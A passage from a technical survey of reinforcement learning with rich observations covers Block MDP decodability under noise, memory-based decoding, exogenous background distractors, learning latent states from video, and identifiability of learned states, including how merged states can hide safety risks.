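Rohatgi and Foster show that a noiseless version of one-context regression is also necessary, so this oracle is close to minimal. Together with the cryptographic separation, their theorem is strong evidence that resets save computation as well as samples.

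A simulator is usually easy to reset, because the program can save its memory and restore it later. A developer who can do this can often also read the latent state and use it to train the decoder directly. But the guarantee then applies to the simulator and does not account for any difference between it and the real system.

Resets are harder in a physical system, but they only have to restore the latent state, not the exact camera image, because the next observation in a Block MDP depends only on the latent state and the action. An engineer might return a robot arm to a marked position, which works only if the position determines everything that affects the next transition. If the motors have warmed up or a part has worn down, the arm may look the same but behave differently, and PCR would combine data from two different states under one label.

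## What happens when observations only nearly determine the state?

Decodability can fail because of hidden conditions, such as the temperature of a robot arm's motors, but also for more ordinary reasons. A box may hide the object the robot has to pick up, a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, and sensor readings are sometimes wrong.

If two states can produce the same image, every function from single images to states makes mistakes, and the remedy is a better sensor or more memory. This problem is easy to confuse with a decoder class that is too small, because both leave a prediction error that more data doesn't remove. A larger class can fix the error only in the second case.

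### Noise in the combination lock

Du and colleagues built a noisy version of their lock, called Lock-Gaussian. Each observation starts as a list of H + 3 numbers, where the first three mark the latent state with a 1 and two 0s and the rest are 0. They then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number. Because the noise can be arbitrarily large, any state can produce any observation, so decodability fails for every σ above zero.

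The violation grows quickly with σ. If the three states are equally likely, the best guess from one observation is the state with the largest of the first three numbers. This guess is wrong about 1.5 times in a trillion for σ = 0.1, 0.04% of the time for σ = 0.2, and 1.7% of the time for σ = 0.3. At σ = 0.3, an agent that decodes this way misreads at least one state in about half of its episodes on a 40-level lock. Two of the four actions are good in each good state, so a misreading leads to the dead end only about half the time. The agent would still earn roughly 70% of the best possible reward.

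PCID had up to 100,000 episodes to solve each lock, using either linear functions or small two-layer networks. With linear functions, it did about as well at σ = 0.1 as on the noise-free lock. Its performance fell as the noise increased, and at σ = 0.3 it failed on the stochastic lock with 40 levels. With networks, it did well at σ = 0.1 and 0.2, but at 0.3 it failed on both the deterministic and stochastic locks with 30 levels. It still almost always found the reward at least once with networks. Du and colleagues suggest that it either made poor use of what it had explored or needed a few more episodes.

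The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise. PCID's theorem requires a function that gives the same output for all observations from one state. A linear function that depends on the first three numbers carries their noise into its output, so the linear version violates realizability as well. A network can remove some of this noise but is probably harder to fit. The researchers describe PCID's performance as degrading gracefully, but they observed this on these locks and no theorem guarantees it.

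### Decoding from the last few observations

Frame-stacking, which treats the last few frames as one observation, can recover a velocity that a single frame doesn't show. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) defines a POMDP as L-step decodable if the last L observations and the actions between them determine the latent state with certainty. A Block MDP is the case L = 1.

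A tabular algorithm that treats each combination of L observations and L − 1 actions as one state is impractical for images, because O possible observations give up to O^L · A^(L−1) such states. Efroni and colleagues propose an algorithm, m-GOLF, whose sample complexity doesn't depend on O. Like OLIVE, it runs the policy of the most optimistic value function that fits its data, but to collect data about a step, it interrupts this policy and takes the last L actions at random. The number of episodes grows as A^L · S · log|G| / ε² times a power of H, where G is a class of value functions. This class must also satisfy a completeness condition, and the researchers don't know whether they can drop it.

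The random actions solve a problem caused by memory. In a Block MDP, a policy can choose each action from the current observation, so earlier observations affect the future only through the latent state. A policy with memory also uses earlier observations directly. Efroni and colleagues give a two-step decodable example in which the Bellman rank is at least proportional to the number of observations, and OLIVE needs at least that many samples. Random actions remove this dependence on earlier observations but add a factor of A^L to the sample complexity.

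No algorithm can avoid this factor in general, because some L-step decodable problems require on the order of A^L / ε² samples. The proof reuses the hard POMDP of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which is essentially a combination lock with uninformative observations. The agent's last L actions determine where it is, so a decoder exists, but the agent still has to find the right sequence by trial and error. With four actions, there are 256 sequences for L = 4 and about a million for L = 10, so the number of samples required can become very large as the memory gets longer.

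L-step decodability still requires certainty. A sensor that is wrong 1% of the time can be wrong L times in a row, so no finite L satisfies the definition.

### A sensor that is wrong 1% of the time

If the sensor's errors are independent and each reading is correct with probability 0.99, then all 100 readings in an episode are correct with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. An agent that trusts every reading will therefore act on a wrong state at least once in about 63% of episodes.

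Memory may help, depending on how the state changes. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and each reading independently has a 1% chance of indicating the wrong one. If the state stays the same throughout the episode, the agent can take a majority vote, which is wrong with probability 0.03% after three readings and 0.001% after five. If the environment draws a new state at random at every step, earlier readings carry no information about the current state, so the error stays at 1% however much the agent remembers.

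Song and colleagues study both cases with a model they call the δ-perturbed Block MDP. A latent state s emits an observation x with probability

(1 − δ) · q(x | s) + δ · E(x | s).

Here q satisfies the usual disjointness condition and E is arbitrary, so a fraction δ of observations may come from another state's block or from no block at all. The noisy sensor is an example with δ = 0.01.

The researchers separate two kinds of error. The decodability error at step h is the probability that the best guess of the latent state is wrong, even when the agent uses everything it has observed and done so far. It equals the average of 1 − max_s b_h(s), where b_h(s) is the probability the agent assigns to state s given that history. The belief contraction error measures how much this belief changes when the agent forgets its older history. It is the average L1 distance between b_h and the belief computed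 from only the last L observations and actions, starting with all states equally likely.

### How many frames are enough?

For δ below 1/8, Song and colleagues prove that the belief contraction error is at most

2√S · (8δ)^(L/2),

whether the transitions are deterministic or random. With ten states and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.04 for four frames and 0.00002 for ten, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 2. With δ = 0.1, it takes 38 frames to fall below 0.1. At δ = 1/8 it stops shrinking. An earlier result of Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi covers every δ below 1/2, but its bound shrinks so slowly that it needs on the order of 2^40 frames, about a trillion, to become useful.

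The proof must cover beliefs that start out badly wrong. Suppose there are two states, and the agent gives the true one a probability of only 0.0001. With the 1% sensor, one correct reading raises this probability to 0.0098, a second to about 0.5, and a third to 0.99. The first reading raises the probability almost a hundredfold but hardly changes the distance to the true belief. Song and colleagues therefore multiply the distance by the largest ratio between the two beliefs' probabilities. The square root of this product shrinks on average by a factor of at least 1/√(8δ) with each observation, and transitions can't increase it.

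Old observations can also become less important because the latent state changes randomly. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) uses this kind of forgetting, among others, to justify policies that depend only on a fixed number of recent steps. An agent following such a policy may have almost as much information about the state as one with perfect memory and still be unsure of it.

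Deterministic transitions reduce this remaining uncertainty because they can't spread a belief over more states. Song and colleagues prove that the decodability error at step h is then at most the smaller of δ and (Cδ)^((h−1)/6), where C is 1,728 in their proof. For δ = 0.01, the bound therefore stays at 1% at every step. For δ = 0.0001, it first falls below δ at step 33. The majority vote suggests that the actual error can fall much faster.

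### Imitating an expert that sees the state

Engineers who can read the latent state in a simulator can train an expert policy that uses it, then train a second policy to imitate the expert from camera images. This is called expert distillation. The second policy must be executable, meaning that it uses only observations and past actions.

With deterministic transitions, noise has a limited effect on this method. Song and colleagues analyse a version with unlimited data and find that the imitator's value is below the expert's by at most a constant times δ, plus 2H√S · (8δ)^(L/2). If δ is below 1/8, using more frames makes the second term arbitrarily small. The first term remains, but it doesn't grow with the length of the episode.

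With random transitions, the errors can add up. In the paper's example, the environment draws one of two states at random at every step, and the agent earns a reward of 1/H whenever its action matches the state. The expert always matches it. For δ up to 1/2, an executable policy matches it with probability at most 1 − δ at each step, so it matches at every step of the episode with probability at most (1 − δ)^H. For the 1% sensor and 100 steps, this bound is again about 37%. In general, the probability of some event differs between the expert and the imitator by at least half of min(1, δH), however much memory the imitator has.

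The loss of reward is much smaller. In this example, a policy that trusts every reading earns 99% of the expert's reward, because each mistake loses only one hundredth of the total. But if a single mistake makes an episode unsafe, the expert never fails and the imitator fails in at least 63% of episodes. This difference matters for any safety bound that assumes decoding errors are rare. Reinforcement learning without an expert has no special difficulty here, because its goal is the best executable policy.

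### Experiments with walking robots

Song and colleagues tested these ideas on three simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark. A two-legged walker has to run, and a dog and a humanoid have to walk. To check decodability, they recorded 2,000 expert episodes per task and trained networks to predict the latent state from the last one to five frames. Errors persisted, especially early in the episode. On a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1, one set of networks had an error of 0.006 for the left elbow's angle and 0.82 for the left ankle's angular velocity. These errors don't prove that decodability fails, because the networks may have been too small or poorly trained, and they didn't receive past actions.

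The main experiment compared three ways to train a policy that acts from three frames. Behavior cloning copies recorded expert episodes. DAgger runs the imitator and trains it on the actions the expert would take in the states the imitator reaches. The third method was reinforcement learning directly from the frames. With no added noise, so that the simulator's transitions were deterministic, DAgger got the best results on all three tasks and took less computing time than reinforcement learning. Behavior cloning was competitive on the walker but did worse on the dog and the humanoid.

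The researchers then made the transitions random by adding Gaussian noise to every motor command, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They trained DAgger and reinforcement learning with two, three and four frames. Extra frames didn't help DAgger but sometimes helped reinforcement learning, though it then took longer to train. Reinforcement learning generally did better relative to DAgger as the noise increased, and outperformed it at the higher noise levels. This is the pattern the theory suggests, although the theory's example is far more random than any walking robot.

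A direct estimate of belief contraction gave weaker support. Song and colleagues compared state predictions from two to five frames with predictions from ten frames. The difference fell only slightly as they added frames. It was largest for the dog task, where reinforcement learning came closest to the best possible result, so this measure doesn't explain where that method works well.

Mistaking one state for another does no harm if the expert would act the same way in both. This suggests training an expert whose actions vary less between similar states. The researchers trained experts with motor noise from 0.1 to 0.5 and distilled each one in an environment with noise of 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise than this produced better imitators than the expert trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. The benefit disappeared when the final environment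 had no motor noise.

### Guarantees with and without tolerance for noise

The theorems for PCID, HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK all assume δ = 0, and noise affects the quantities these algorithms learn. In the earlier example for PCID, states s1 and s2 have the backward vectors (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0). If an image comes from s1 with probability 0.7 and from s2 with probability 0.3, the best prediction is the mixture (0.66, 0.34, 0, 0), which lies between the two clusters. PCID's clustering rule may count it as a third state. HOMER has a similar problem because the emission probability no longer cancels when an image can come from several states. BRIEE's success on a lock without decodability was an experimental result, like PCID's.

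A crude argument extends any of these theorems to a tiny δ. If the learner sees N observations, the probability that any of them comes from the arbitrary distribution E is at most Nδ. If none does, the data look exactly like data from a Block MDP. In Lock-Gaussian with σ = 0.1, 100,000 episodes of 40 steps give Nδ of about 0.000006, so this test barely violates decodability. MusIK's bound for a million-weight network was at least 3.5 × 10^24 episodes of ten steps. Keeping Nδ below 1% there would require δ below 3 × 10^−28, which no camera could achieve.

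Other guarantees weaken gradually as δ increases. Song and colleagues show that reinforcement learning without access to latent states can find a policy whose loss is at most (8δ)^(L/3) times a polynomial in S, H and the number of possible observations. The running time also grows with the number of observations raised to a power proportional to L, so the method tolerates noise only in environments with few observations.

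*Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) removes the dependence on the number of observations. Its algorithm, OMLE, works in observable POMDPs, where different beliefs always lead to clearly different observation distributions. Every perturbed Block MDP with δ below 1/2 has this property, and the theory also covers Gaussian noise like that in Lock-Gaussian. OMLE keeps all models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, and acts on the model that predicts the most reward. It therefore needs a class of emission models, as Rep-UCB does, and must solve a search problem like OLIVE's. None of these results combines noise tolerance, image-sized observations and practical computation using only a decoder class.

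Planning with a known model requires much less certainty about the state. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) assumes that some decoder recovers each latent state from one observation with probability at least ρ, which can be well below one half. In a perturbed Block MDP, ρ is at least 1 − δ. Over a number of steps proportional to 1/ρ, the decoder is very likely to be right at least once. The planner can't identify that step, so it keeps a probability for each possible one. Its running time is a polynomial in the problem size, raised to a power proportional to log(H/ε)/ρ, which grows smoothly as ρ falls. A lower bound by Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi also applies to this setting. It rules out polynomial-time planning if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, but AI systems refuted that hypothesis in October 2026.

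Dobson and colleagues also show that a computer can find the largest valid ρ efficiently from a table of emission probabilities. An engineer could therefore check this assumption for a simple sensor with a known error rate. For a camera, writing down such a table is as hard as specifying the emission models that Rep-UCB needs.

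## What if the background changes or the latent space is large?

Even when every image determines its latent state, there may be far too many latent states to learn. Suppose a robot can be in 50 places, and its camera also shows ten cars on a street behind it, each in one of 20 positions. A car's position now helps predict its position in the next image, so it must be part of the latent state in a Block MDP. If the cars instead jumped to random positions before every frame, they would add no latent states, because the emission rule can draw a new background each time. With real traffic, the 50 places become 50 × 20^10, or about 5 × 10^14, latent states, and the bounds for PCID, HOMER and MusIK all grow with powers of that number.

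### Separating the agent from the background

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, introduced the Exogenous Block MDP for this case. Its latent state has two parts: an endogenous state s, which the agent can affect, and an exogenous state ξ, which it can't. The two parts start independently and change independently:

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ).

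Each image still determines both s and ξ. The goal is to learn s from an amount of data that depends on the number of endogenous states, S, but not on the number of values ξ can take.

The equation rules out influence in either direction. Cars behind a fence satisfy it, but a car that can hit the robot does not, because the robot's next state then depends on the car. An engineer who wants to prevent collisions therefore can't treat the traffic as noise. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies a model in which the background can affect the agent's state. In its inventory example, the next stock is max(x + a − ξ′, 0), where x is the current stock, a is the order and ξ′ is the demand. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli prove in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) that when actions don't affect the exogenous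 part but that part may matter to the agent, the leading term of the regret grows with the number of exogenous states, and no algorithm can avoid this.

When the background is irrelevant, S policies are enough to form a policy cover. Efroni and colleagues show that policies ignoring the background reach every combination of s and ξ as often as any policy could, because no policy can change the probability of ξ.

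Earlier algorithms don't use this. HOMER's fake transitions combine images from different episodes, so they often show cars in places they could not have reached. These impossible movements help the classifier tell fake transitions from real ones, so HOMER may split each endogenous state into as many pieces as there are backgrounds. The Bellman rank can also grow with the number of exogenous states, which makes OLIVE's bound useless too.

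### Comparing paths

Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, PPE (Predictive Path Elimination), assumes that actions have almost deterministic effects on the endogenous state. A fixed sequence of actions, which they call a path, then nearly always leads to the same endogenous state. At each level, PPE goes through four steps:

1. Extend each path from the previous level by every possible action, which gives at most SA paths.
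2. Pick one of these paths at random, follow it, and record the final image. Repeat this many times.
3. Train a classifier to predict from the image which path the agent followed.
4. Compare the predicted probabilities of each pair of paths. If they are nearly equal on average, the two paths lead to the same state, so drop one.

The background cancels in the third step. An image x with latent state (s, ξ) appears after path v with probability q(x | s, ξ) · P(s | v) · P(ξ). By Bayes' rule, the ideal prediction is

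P(v | x) = P(s | v) / Σ P(s | v′),

where the sum runs over all the paths. With deterministic transitions, two paths to the same state get identical predictions. If n paths are in use and two of them lead to different states, their predictions differ by 2/n on average. PPE drops a path if the estimated difference is at most 5/(8n). For 12 paths, the true difference is either 0 or 0.17, and the threshold is 0.05.

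This cancellation requires the agent to choose its path without looking at the images. If the agent turned left whenever a red car passed, a red car in the final image would help predict the path.

PPE needs about S²A²H log(|F|SAH/δ) episodes, where F is the class of classifiers. This bound is much smaller than those for general Block MDPs, but it requires nearly deterministic transitions. The transition probabilities may differ from deterministic ones by an L1 distance of at most 1/(4SH). With ten endogenous states and 100 steps per episode, an action may have an unexpected effect with a probability of at most 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 10 in the stochastic combination lock.

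Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on deterministic locks with ten actions, adding background bits that each flipped with probability 0.1 at every step. PPE solved all the locks, which had up to 40 levels. HOMER and a method based on predicting the last action failed even with five levels and 500,000 episodes. In a grid world with drifting ellipses drawn over the image, PPE needed 200,000 episodes per level to stop merging paths that lead to different states. With 500,000, it still left 56 of roughly 200,000 pairs unmerged, including some it should have merged, which wastes data but doesn't cause it to miss any states.

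### Learning from one long run

PPE has to start every episode from the same endogenous state. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) proposes AC-State (Agent Control-Endogenous State), which can learn from one uninterrupted run. AC-State predicts the first action the agent took between two images k steps apart, where k varies. Among the encoders that allow the best possible predictions, it looks for the one with the fewest distinct outputs.

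If the policy that collected the data ignored the background, the best prediction depends only on the two endogenous states. The limit on outputs removes the background, because without it an encoder could copy the whole image and predict equally well. The longer gaps keep the encoder from merging different endogenous states, for the same reason as in MusIK.

Lamb and colleagues prove that a grouping coarser than the true endogenous states can't give the best predictions. The proof assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how many samples are needed. It also assumes that endogenous transitions are deterministic and that the agent can get from any endogenous state to any other within a bounded number of steps. The last assumption excludes irreversible events, such as a robot breaking or getting permanently stuck, which are often the focus of a safety analysis.

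*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) describes a five-state periodic process on which AC-State fails. In a periodic process, the agent may be able to reach one state only after an even number of steps and another only after an odd number, so AC-State's training objective may never require it to distinguish them. The paper's alternative, ACDF, also predicts the next latent state. This makes training harder because the states it predicts keep changing as the encoder learns.

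To test AC-State, Lamb and colleagues moved a real robot arm between nine positions for six hours and collected 14,000 images that had a television, flashing lights and people in the background. AC-State recovered the nine positions perfectly. A predictor of the last action merged three of them, as the theory suggests, and an autoencoder merged positions that looked similar. In another test, each image showed nine mazes, each with a moving agent, and the learner controlled only one of the agents. AC-State identified that agent's position almost perfectly from 3,000 samples.

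In a harder version, a third of the actions sent the agent back to the start. With 25,000 samples, AC-State visited the whole maze by planning routes to rarely seen states, while a random policy reached at most a quarter of it. The theory requires the policy to ignore the background, but this may not have held exactly because the plans depended on the learned encoder.

### When video is enough

AC-State needs a record of the agent's actions, which most video lacks. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* that video alone is enough to learn the latent state in an ordinary Block MDP, under a few conditions. One method they analyse, forward modeling, predicts a later frame from the state decoded from the current frame. Another, temporal contrastive learning, distinguishes real pairs of frames from fake ones,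 as HOMER does, but without using actions.

Every state reachable at a given step must make up at least a share η_min of the video frames for that step, and whoever acted in the videos must have ignored the noise. The function classes must contain the right predictors. Any two latent states must also lead to different futures, by a margin β. For forward modeling with n videos, the decoder is then wrong on at most a fraction

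4S³H² / (η_min²β) · √(log(|F||Φ|/δ) / n)

of each state's images, where F is the class of models that predict frames. The agent still has to act in the environment to learn a task, but the number of episodes for this no longer depends on |Φ|. For a robot, replacing new episodes with existing video could save a lot of money.

With exogenous noise, the guarantee no longer holds. Misra and colleagues use an example much like the nine mazes, in which nothing in the video shows which maze the learner will control, so a decoder has to encode all of them. They prove that if a decoder learned from video has at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) outputs, there is a process in which any policy based on that decoder falls short of the best value by more than ε. For ε = 0.01, this applies to decoders with up to about 17 million outputs. Neither more video nor more episodes with the finished decoder would help. With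 action labels, AC-State solved the nine mazes from 3,000 samples.

Experiments with a grid world and a shooting game agree with this. Misra and colleagues drew ten colored diamonds over each image. Forward modeling still led to a good policy when the diamonds appeared at random in every frame of the grid world. When they moved along fixed paths, contrastive learning failed completely, probably because the diamonds alone revealed which pairs were real. Forward modeling still worked but did much worse in the grid world. A method trained with action labels still performed well.

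Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, avoid the impossibility result by using videos of two agents that behave differently. Suppose agent A goes left at a junction 80% of the time and agent B 50% of the time, while the trees in the background sway the same way for both. With equally many videos of each, left transitions are 1.6 times as common in A's videos as in B's, and right transitions are 0.4 times as common. The swaying doesn't help identify which agent a video shows.

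Their algorithm, CRAFT, trains a model to estimate this ratio from two successive frames. The ideal estimate depends only on the two endogenous states. Starting from the known first state, CRAFT groups transitions with similar ratios, treats each group as a next state, and repeats the process from those states. If transitions from two states lead to images that a classifier can't tell apart, CRAFT merges those next states.

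CRAFT assumes deterministic endogenous transitions, agents that ignore the background, and videos that cover every transition. At every state, the two agents' relative preferences between any two next states must differ by a factor of at least e^α. The bound grows as 1/α⁴, so nearly identical agents are of little use. In a toy problem with one controllable feature among 128, CRAFT's decoders were right 86.4% of the time with 500 videos per agent and over 99.9% with 5,000. The researchers designed this problem to make simpler classifiers fail, so the result is weak evidence of how CRAFT would perform on real video.

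Many robotics researchers instead infer "latent actions" from video. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and another reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and the code. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, point out that new background details appear only in the second frame, so the code must contain them for the reconstruction to be accurate. They prove that in a linear model, under mild conditions, the code with the lowest loss always depends on the second frame's background.

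They also tested an existing latent-action model on robot videos by replacing the robot with a different one in the second frame only. The model's reconstruction resembled the edited frame more than the real one, so the code contained information about the robot's appearance as well as its motion. Lee and colleagues show that a few action labels, or an image encoder less sensitive to the background, can reduce the problem.

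### Factored and continuous states

The part of the world that the agent controls can be large too. A building with 20 doors, each open or closed, has about a million latent states. If each door's next position depends only on its current position and that of one other door, the process is a factored MDP, and four numbers per door, or 80 in total, describe the effect of an action. Misra and colleagues (2021) gave an algorithm that learns factored latent states from rich observations. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of the cases in which the number of samples needed is polynomial in log|Φ| and in the number needed to learn the same process with visible states.

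For continuous states, such as the angles of a robot arm, Song, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Latent Dynamics*, propose a model called RichCLD. It assumes that similar actions in nearby states lead to similar distributions of next states. A fine grid can then approximate the state space, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. If states have dimension d_S and actions have dimension d_A, the number of episodes in their bound grows as

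(1/ε)^(2d_S + 3d_A + 2).

For a cart with a position, a velocity and one motor, the exponent is 9, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 512. For an arm with six angles and six motors, the exponent is 32, so halving ε multiplies it by about four billion. If the agent could see the states, the best possible exponent would be d_S + d_A + 2, which is 5 for the cart and 14 for the arm. Song and colleagues don't know whether the whole difference is necessary.

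The smoothness of the transitions matters here. If only the best achievable values vary smoothly with the state and action, some algorithms can learn efficiently when the states are visible. But Song and colleagues prove that with rich observations, the number of episodes needed under the same assumption can grow in proportion to |Φ| instead of log|Φ|.

### When knowing the latent dynamics doesn't help

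Amortila and colleagues extend this lower bound to a case where the agent knows the latent transitions and rewards exactly and only needs to find the right decoder among |Φ| candidates. They construct problems with two actions that still require on the order of |Φ|/log|Φ| episodes.

Eight binary trees, numbered 0 to 7, can illustrate their construction. Each tree has eight leaves, also numbered 0 to 7, and the agent reaches a leaf by going left or right three times. Every episode begins at the root of a random tree, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches the leaf with the same number as the tree. If the agent can see the tree's number, it can go straight to the matching leaf without learning anything.

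Each observation shows the tree's number plus an unknown shift k, wrapping around after 7. If k = 2, tree 3 looks like tree 5. The decoder class contains eight decoders, one for each possible shift, so realizability holds. In this example, an agent that sees tree 5 and goes to leaf 3 gets the reward and learns that k = 2. If it goes to any other leaf, it rules out only one value of k. The agent can't learn anything about k from its moves through the tree because all the trees have the same shape.

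With 2^20 trees, an episode has 20 steps and log|Φ| is about 14, but trying the shifts one by one takes about half a million episodes on average. The theorems for Block MDPs still hold because their bounds are polynomial in the number of latent states, which is larger than |Φ| here. The random choice of tree is also essential, because if every episode began in the same latent state and the transitions were deterministic, the agent could compute the best action sequence in advance and ignore the observations.

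Amortila and colleagues use this construction to show that many common assumptions about value functions, including low Bellman rank of the latent process, are not enough for efficient learning from rich observations. The agent needs a good decoder before it can use a pattern in the values, and the pattern doesn't provide enough information to find that decoder.

### When a large latent space is still learnable

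Assumptions about the transitions can be more useful. Amortila and colleagues prove a positive result for processes with low pushforward coverability, which they define as

C = max over h of (min over μ of (max over s, a, s′ of p_h(s′ | s, a) / μ(s′))).

Here μ is a probability distribution over next states. C is small if one μ gives every next state a probability not much lower than any transition gives it. With S states, C is at most S, because μ can be uniform, but it can be much smaller. Suppose a drone's map has a million cells, and after every action the wind scatters the drone evenly over 100,000 of them. Each transition probability is at most 1/100,000, compared with 1/1,000,000 under the uniform distribution, so C is at most 10. In the example with eight trees, the agent can reach each of the 64 leaves with certainty from the node above it, so C is 64.

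The number of episodes is polynomial in C, A, H, 1/ε, log|Φ| and the logarithm of the number of candidate latent models, and it depends on the number of states S only through log log S. The theorem also covers exogenous noise if the background is only weakly correlated over time. It is less useful when the background moves predictably, because C is then at least the number of possible backgrounds. The proof relies on GOLF, an optimistic search over value functions that is not computationally efficient.

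### Revealing the states after each episode

A developer may be able to record the true latent states during training, for example with a simulator or with motion sensors that the finished robot won't have. Amortila and colleagues study this setting, called hindsight observability, in which the learner acts from images but sees the true states after each episode. In the tree problem, seeing the true states would reveal the shift after one episode.

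Their reduction, O2L, works with any algorithm designed for visible states. It fits a decoder to the states revealed so far, runs the algorithm for K episodes on the decoded states, and then repeats both steps with a new decoder, for T rounds in total. The final policy picks one of the T results at random. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its expected loss is at most

loss of the original algorithm after K episodes + HK log|Φ| / T.

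The second term contains K because a decoding error in any of the K episodes can mislead the algorithm. If the algorithm's own loss falls as 1/√K, the reduction needs about H log|Φ|/ε⁵ episodes. The reduction is computationally efficient if the algorithm and the decoder training are. The revealed states also help with a safety case because they let the developer measure how often the decoder is wrong.

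Amortila and colleagues also give a version that has no access to the true states. It fits a decoder and a latent model together so that the model predicts the next decoded state, and it favors models that predict a high reward. This optimism helps it avoid the trivial decoder that maps every image to the same state. This version needs stronger assumptions about the function classes and the transitions, and its bound grows as 1/ε¹⁴. Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies that bound by about 16,000, compared with 32 when the states are revealed.

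## Are the learned states the true ones?

Even with unlimited data and computing time, a learner could recover the true latent states only if no other description of the world fit the same data. Theorists call a latent state identifiable if all descriptions that fit the data agree on it, up to some stated change. Some changes are harmless, such as swapping the names of two states or measuring a position in inches instead of centimeters. Others, such as merging two states into one, can hide information that a safety analysis needs.

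Unordered images alone don't identify the latent states of a Block MDP. Any division of the images into S groups reproduces the data perfectly if each group is treated as a latent state, with the group's frequency as the state's probability and the distribution of images within the group as its emission rule. This is true even if the groups depend only on the color of the top left pixel. Unless the decoder class excludes such groupings, only the transitions can rule them out.

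### What transitions can identify

If PCID's separation margin γ is positive, transitions identify the states up to relabeling. Du and colleagues prove a guarantee for PCID that is stronger than a typical identifiability theorem because it holds after a finite number of episodes.

Without the margin, some states may be impossible to separate. Let s₁ and s₂ be two latent states at the same level, and suppose that for some constant c,

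p(s₁ | s, a) = c · p(s₂ | s, a)

for every earlier state s and action a. An image from s₁ then has the same probable history as an image from s₂, because c cancels in Bayes' rule. If every action also leads from both states to the same next states with the same probabilities, their futures match too. Such states are kinematically inseparable, and Misra and colleagues count them as one state in the canonical form. They treat this as a way to define "state" that excludes no environments.

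### When a merged state is partly unsafe

Suppose a robot puts a glass vial in a rack and then leaves the room. The vial cracks 1% of the time. The camera shows the crack, but the crack doesn't affect anything the robot sees or does afterwards. The states "intact" and "cracked" meet both conditions, with c = 1/99, so a learner may merge them. If a policy reaches the merged state in half of its episodes, a vial cracks in 0.5% of episodes. But the learned model would be equally accurate if vials never cracked or always did. An engineer who has only the model can conclude only that the probability of a crack in an episode is between 0 and 50%.

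Such mergers are most likely at the end of an episode, where no later transition can separate the states. For this reason, HOMER's forward decoder gives all images at the last level the same value. If a safe stop and a crash always follow the same actions in the same proportion, nothing in HOMER's training separates them.

The images still contain the missing information. Castro, Panangaden and Precup discuss trace equivalence in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Two states are trace equivalent if every action sequence produces the same distribution over observation sequences from both. Two different latent states in a Block MDP can't produce the same image, so they are never trace equivalent if the observation sequence includes the current image. A person looking at the images could easily sort the cracked vials from the intact ones, but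 the transitions give the learner no reason to do so.

One remedy is to define safety on observations, using a function supplied by the user to mark unsafe images, and to analyze how often those images occur. Misra and colleagues already define rewards on images, so their theorem allows a reward of 1 for an unsafe image at a chosen step. HOMER would then search for the policy most likely to produce an unsafe image at that step, and would come within ε of the highest possible probability if its policy class is also complete for this reward. Engineers could run that policy in a simulator to estimate the worst-case risk at that step.

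Another remedy is to label a sample of images. Few labels may be enough, because every policy reaches two inseparable states in the same ratio. If an engineer labels 10,000 images of the merged state and finds about 100 cracked vials, the estimated share is 1%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying this share by another policy's probability of reaching the merged state gives the risk of a cracked vial under that policy. However, the share is constant only if the states really are inseparable. If the learner merged them because it had too little data or a poor decoder class, a hasty policy might crack far more vials than the one that produced the labeled images. The share also doesn't help a monitor that has to stop the robot when a particular vial cracks, because the monitor needs a decoder that separates the two states.

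### Bisimulation

Safety labels can also determine the grouping from the start. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* by Dean and Givan (1997) gives an algorithm that starts with any division of the states into groups and splits them only as far as necessary to make the transitions between groups well defined. The result is closely related to bisimulation. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) takes its definition of this term from Givan, Dean and Greig (2003). A grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same group satisfy

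R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a)

for every action a and every group G, where R is the expected reward and P(G | s, a) is the probability of moving into G. The coarsest such grouping gives the smallest model that preserves the rewards and the transitions between groups.

For example, suppose a system has five states and a single action. State u is unsafe and permanent. States v and w each lead to u with probability 0.1 and otherwise to y. State y leads to z, and z is permanent. The algorithm starts with two groups, {u} and {v, w, y, z}. States v and w can reach u in one step but y and z can't, so the second group splits into {v, w} and {y, z}. For each group, v now has the same probability of entering it as w, and y the same as z, so the algorithm stops. These three groups are enough to compute the exact probability of an accident from any of the five states.

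Without the label on u, all five states would stay in one group, since each moves into that group with probability 1. Misra and colleagues likewise note that in Block MDPs, merging all observations is a valid bisimulation if we ignore rewards, but is useless for exploration. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that bisimulation methods may work poorly when rewards are rare or absent. Misra and colleagues also cite a proof that learning a bisimulation with rewards can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon.

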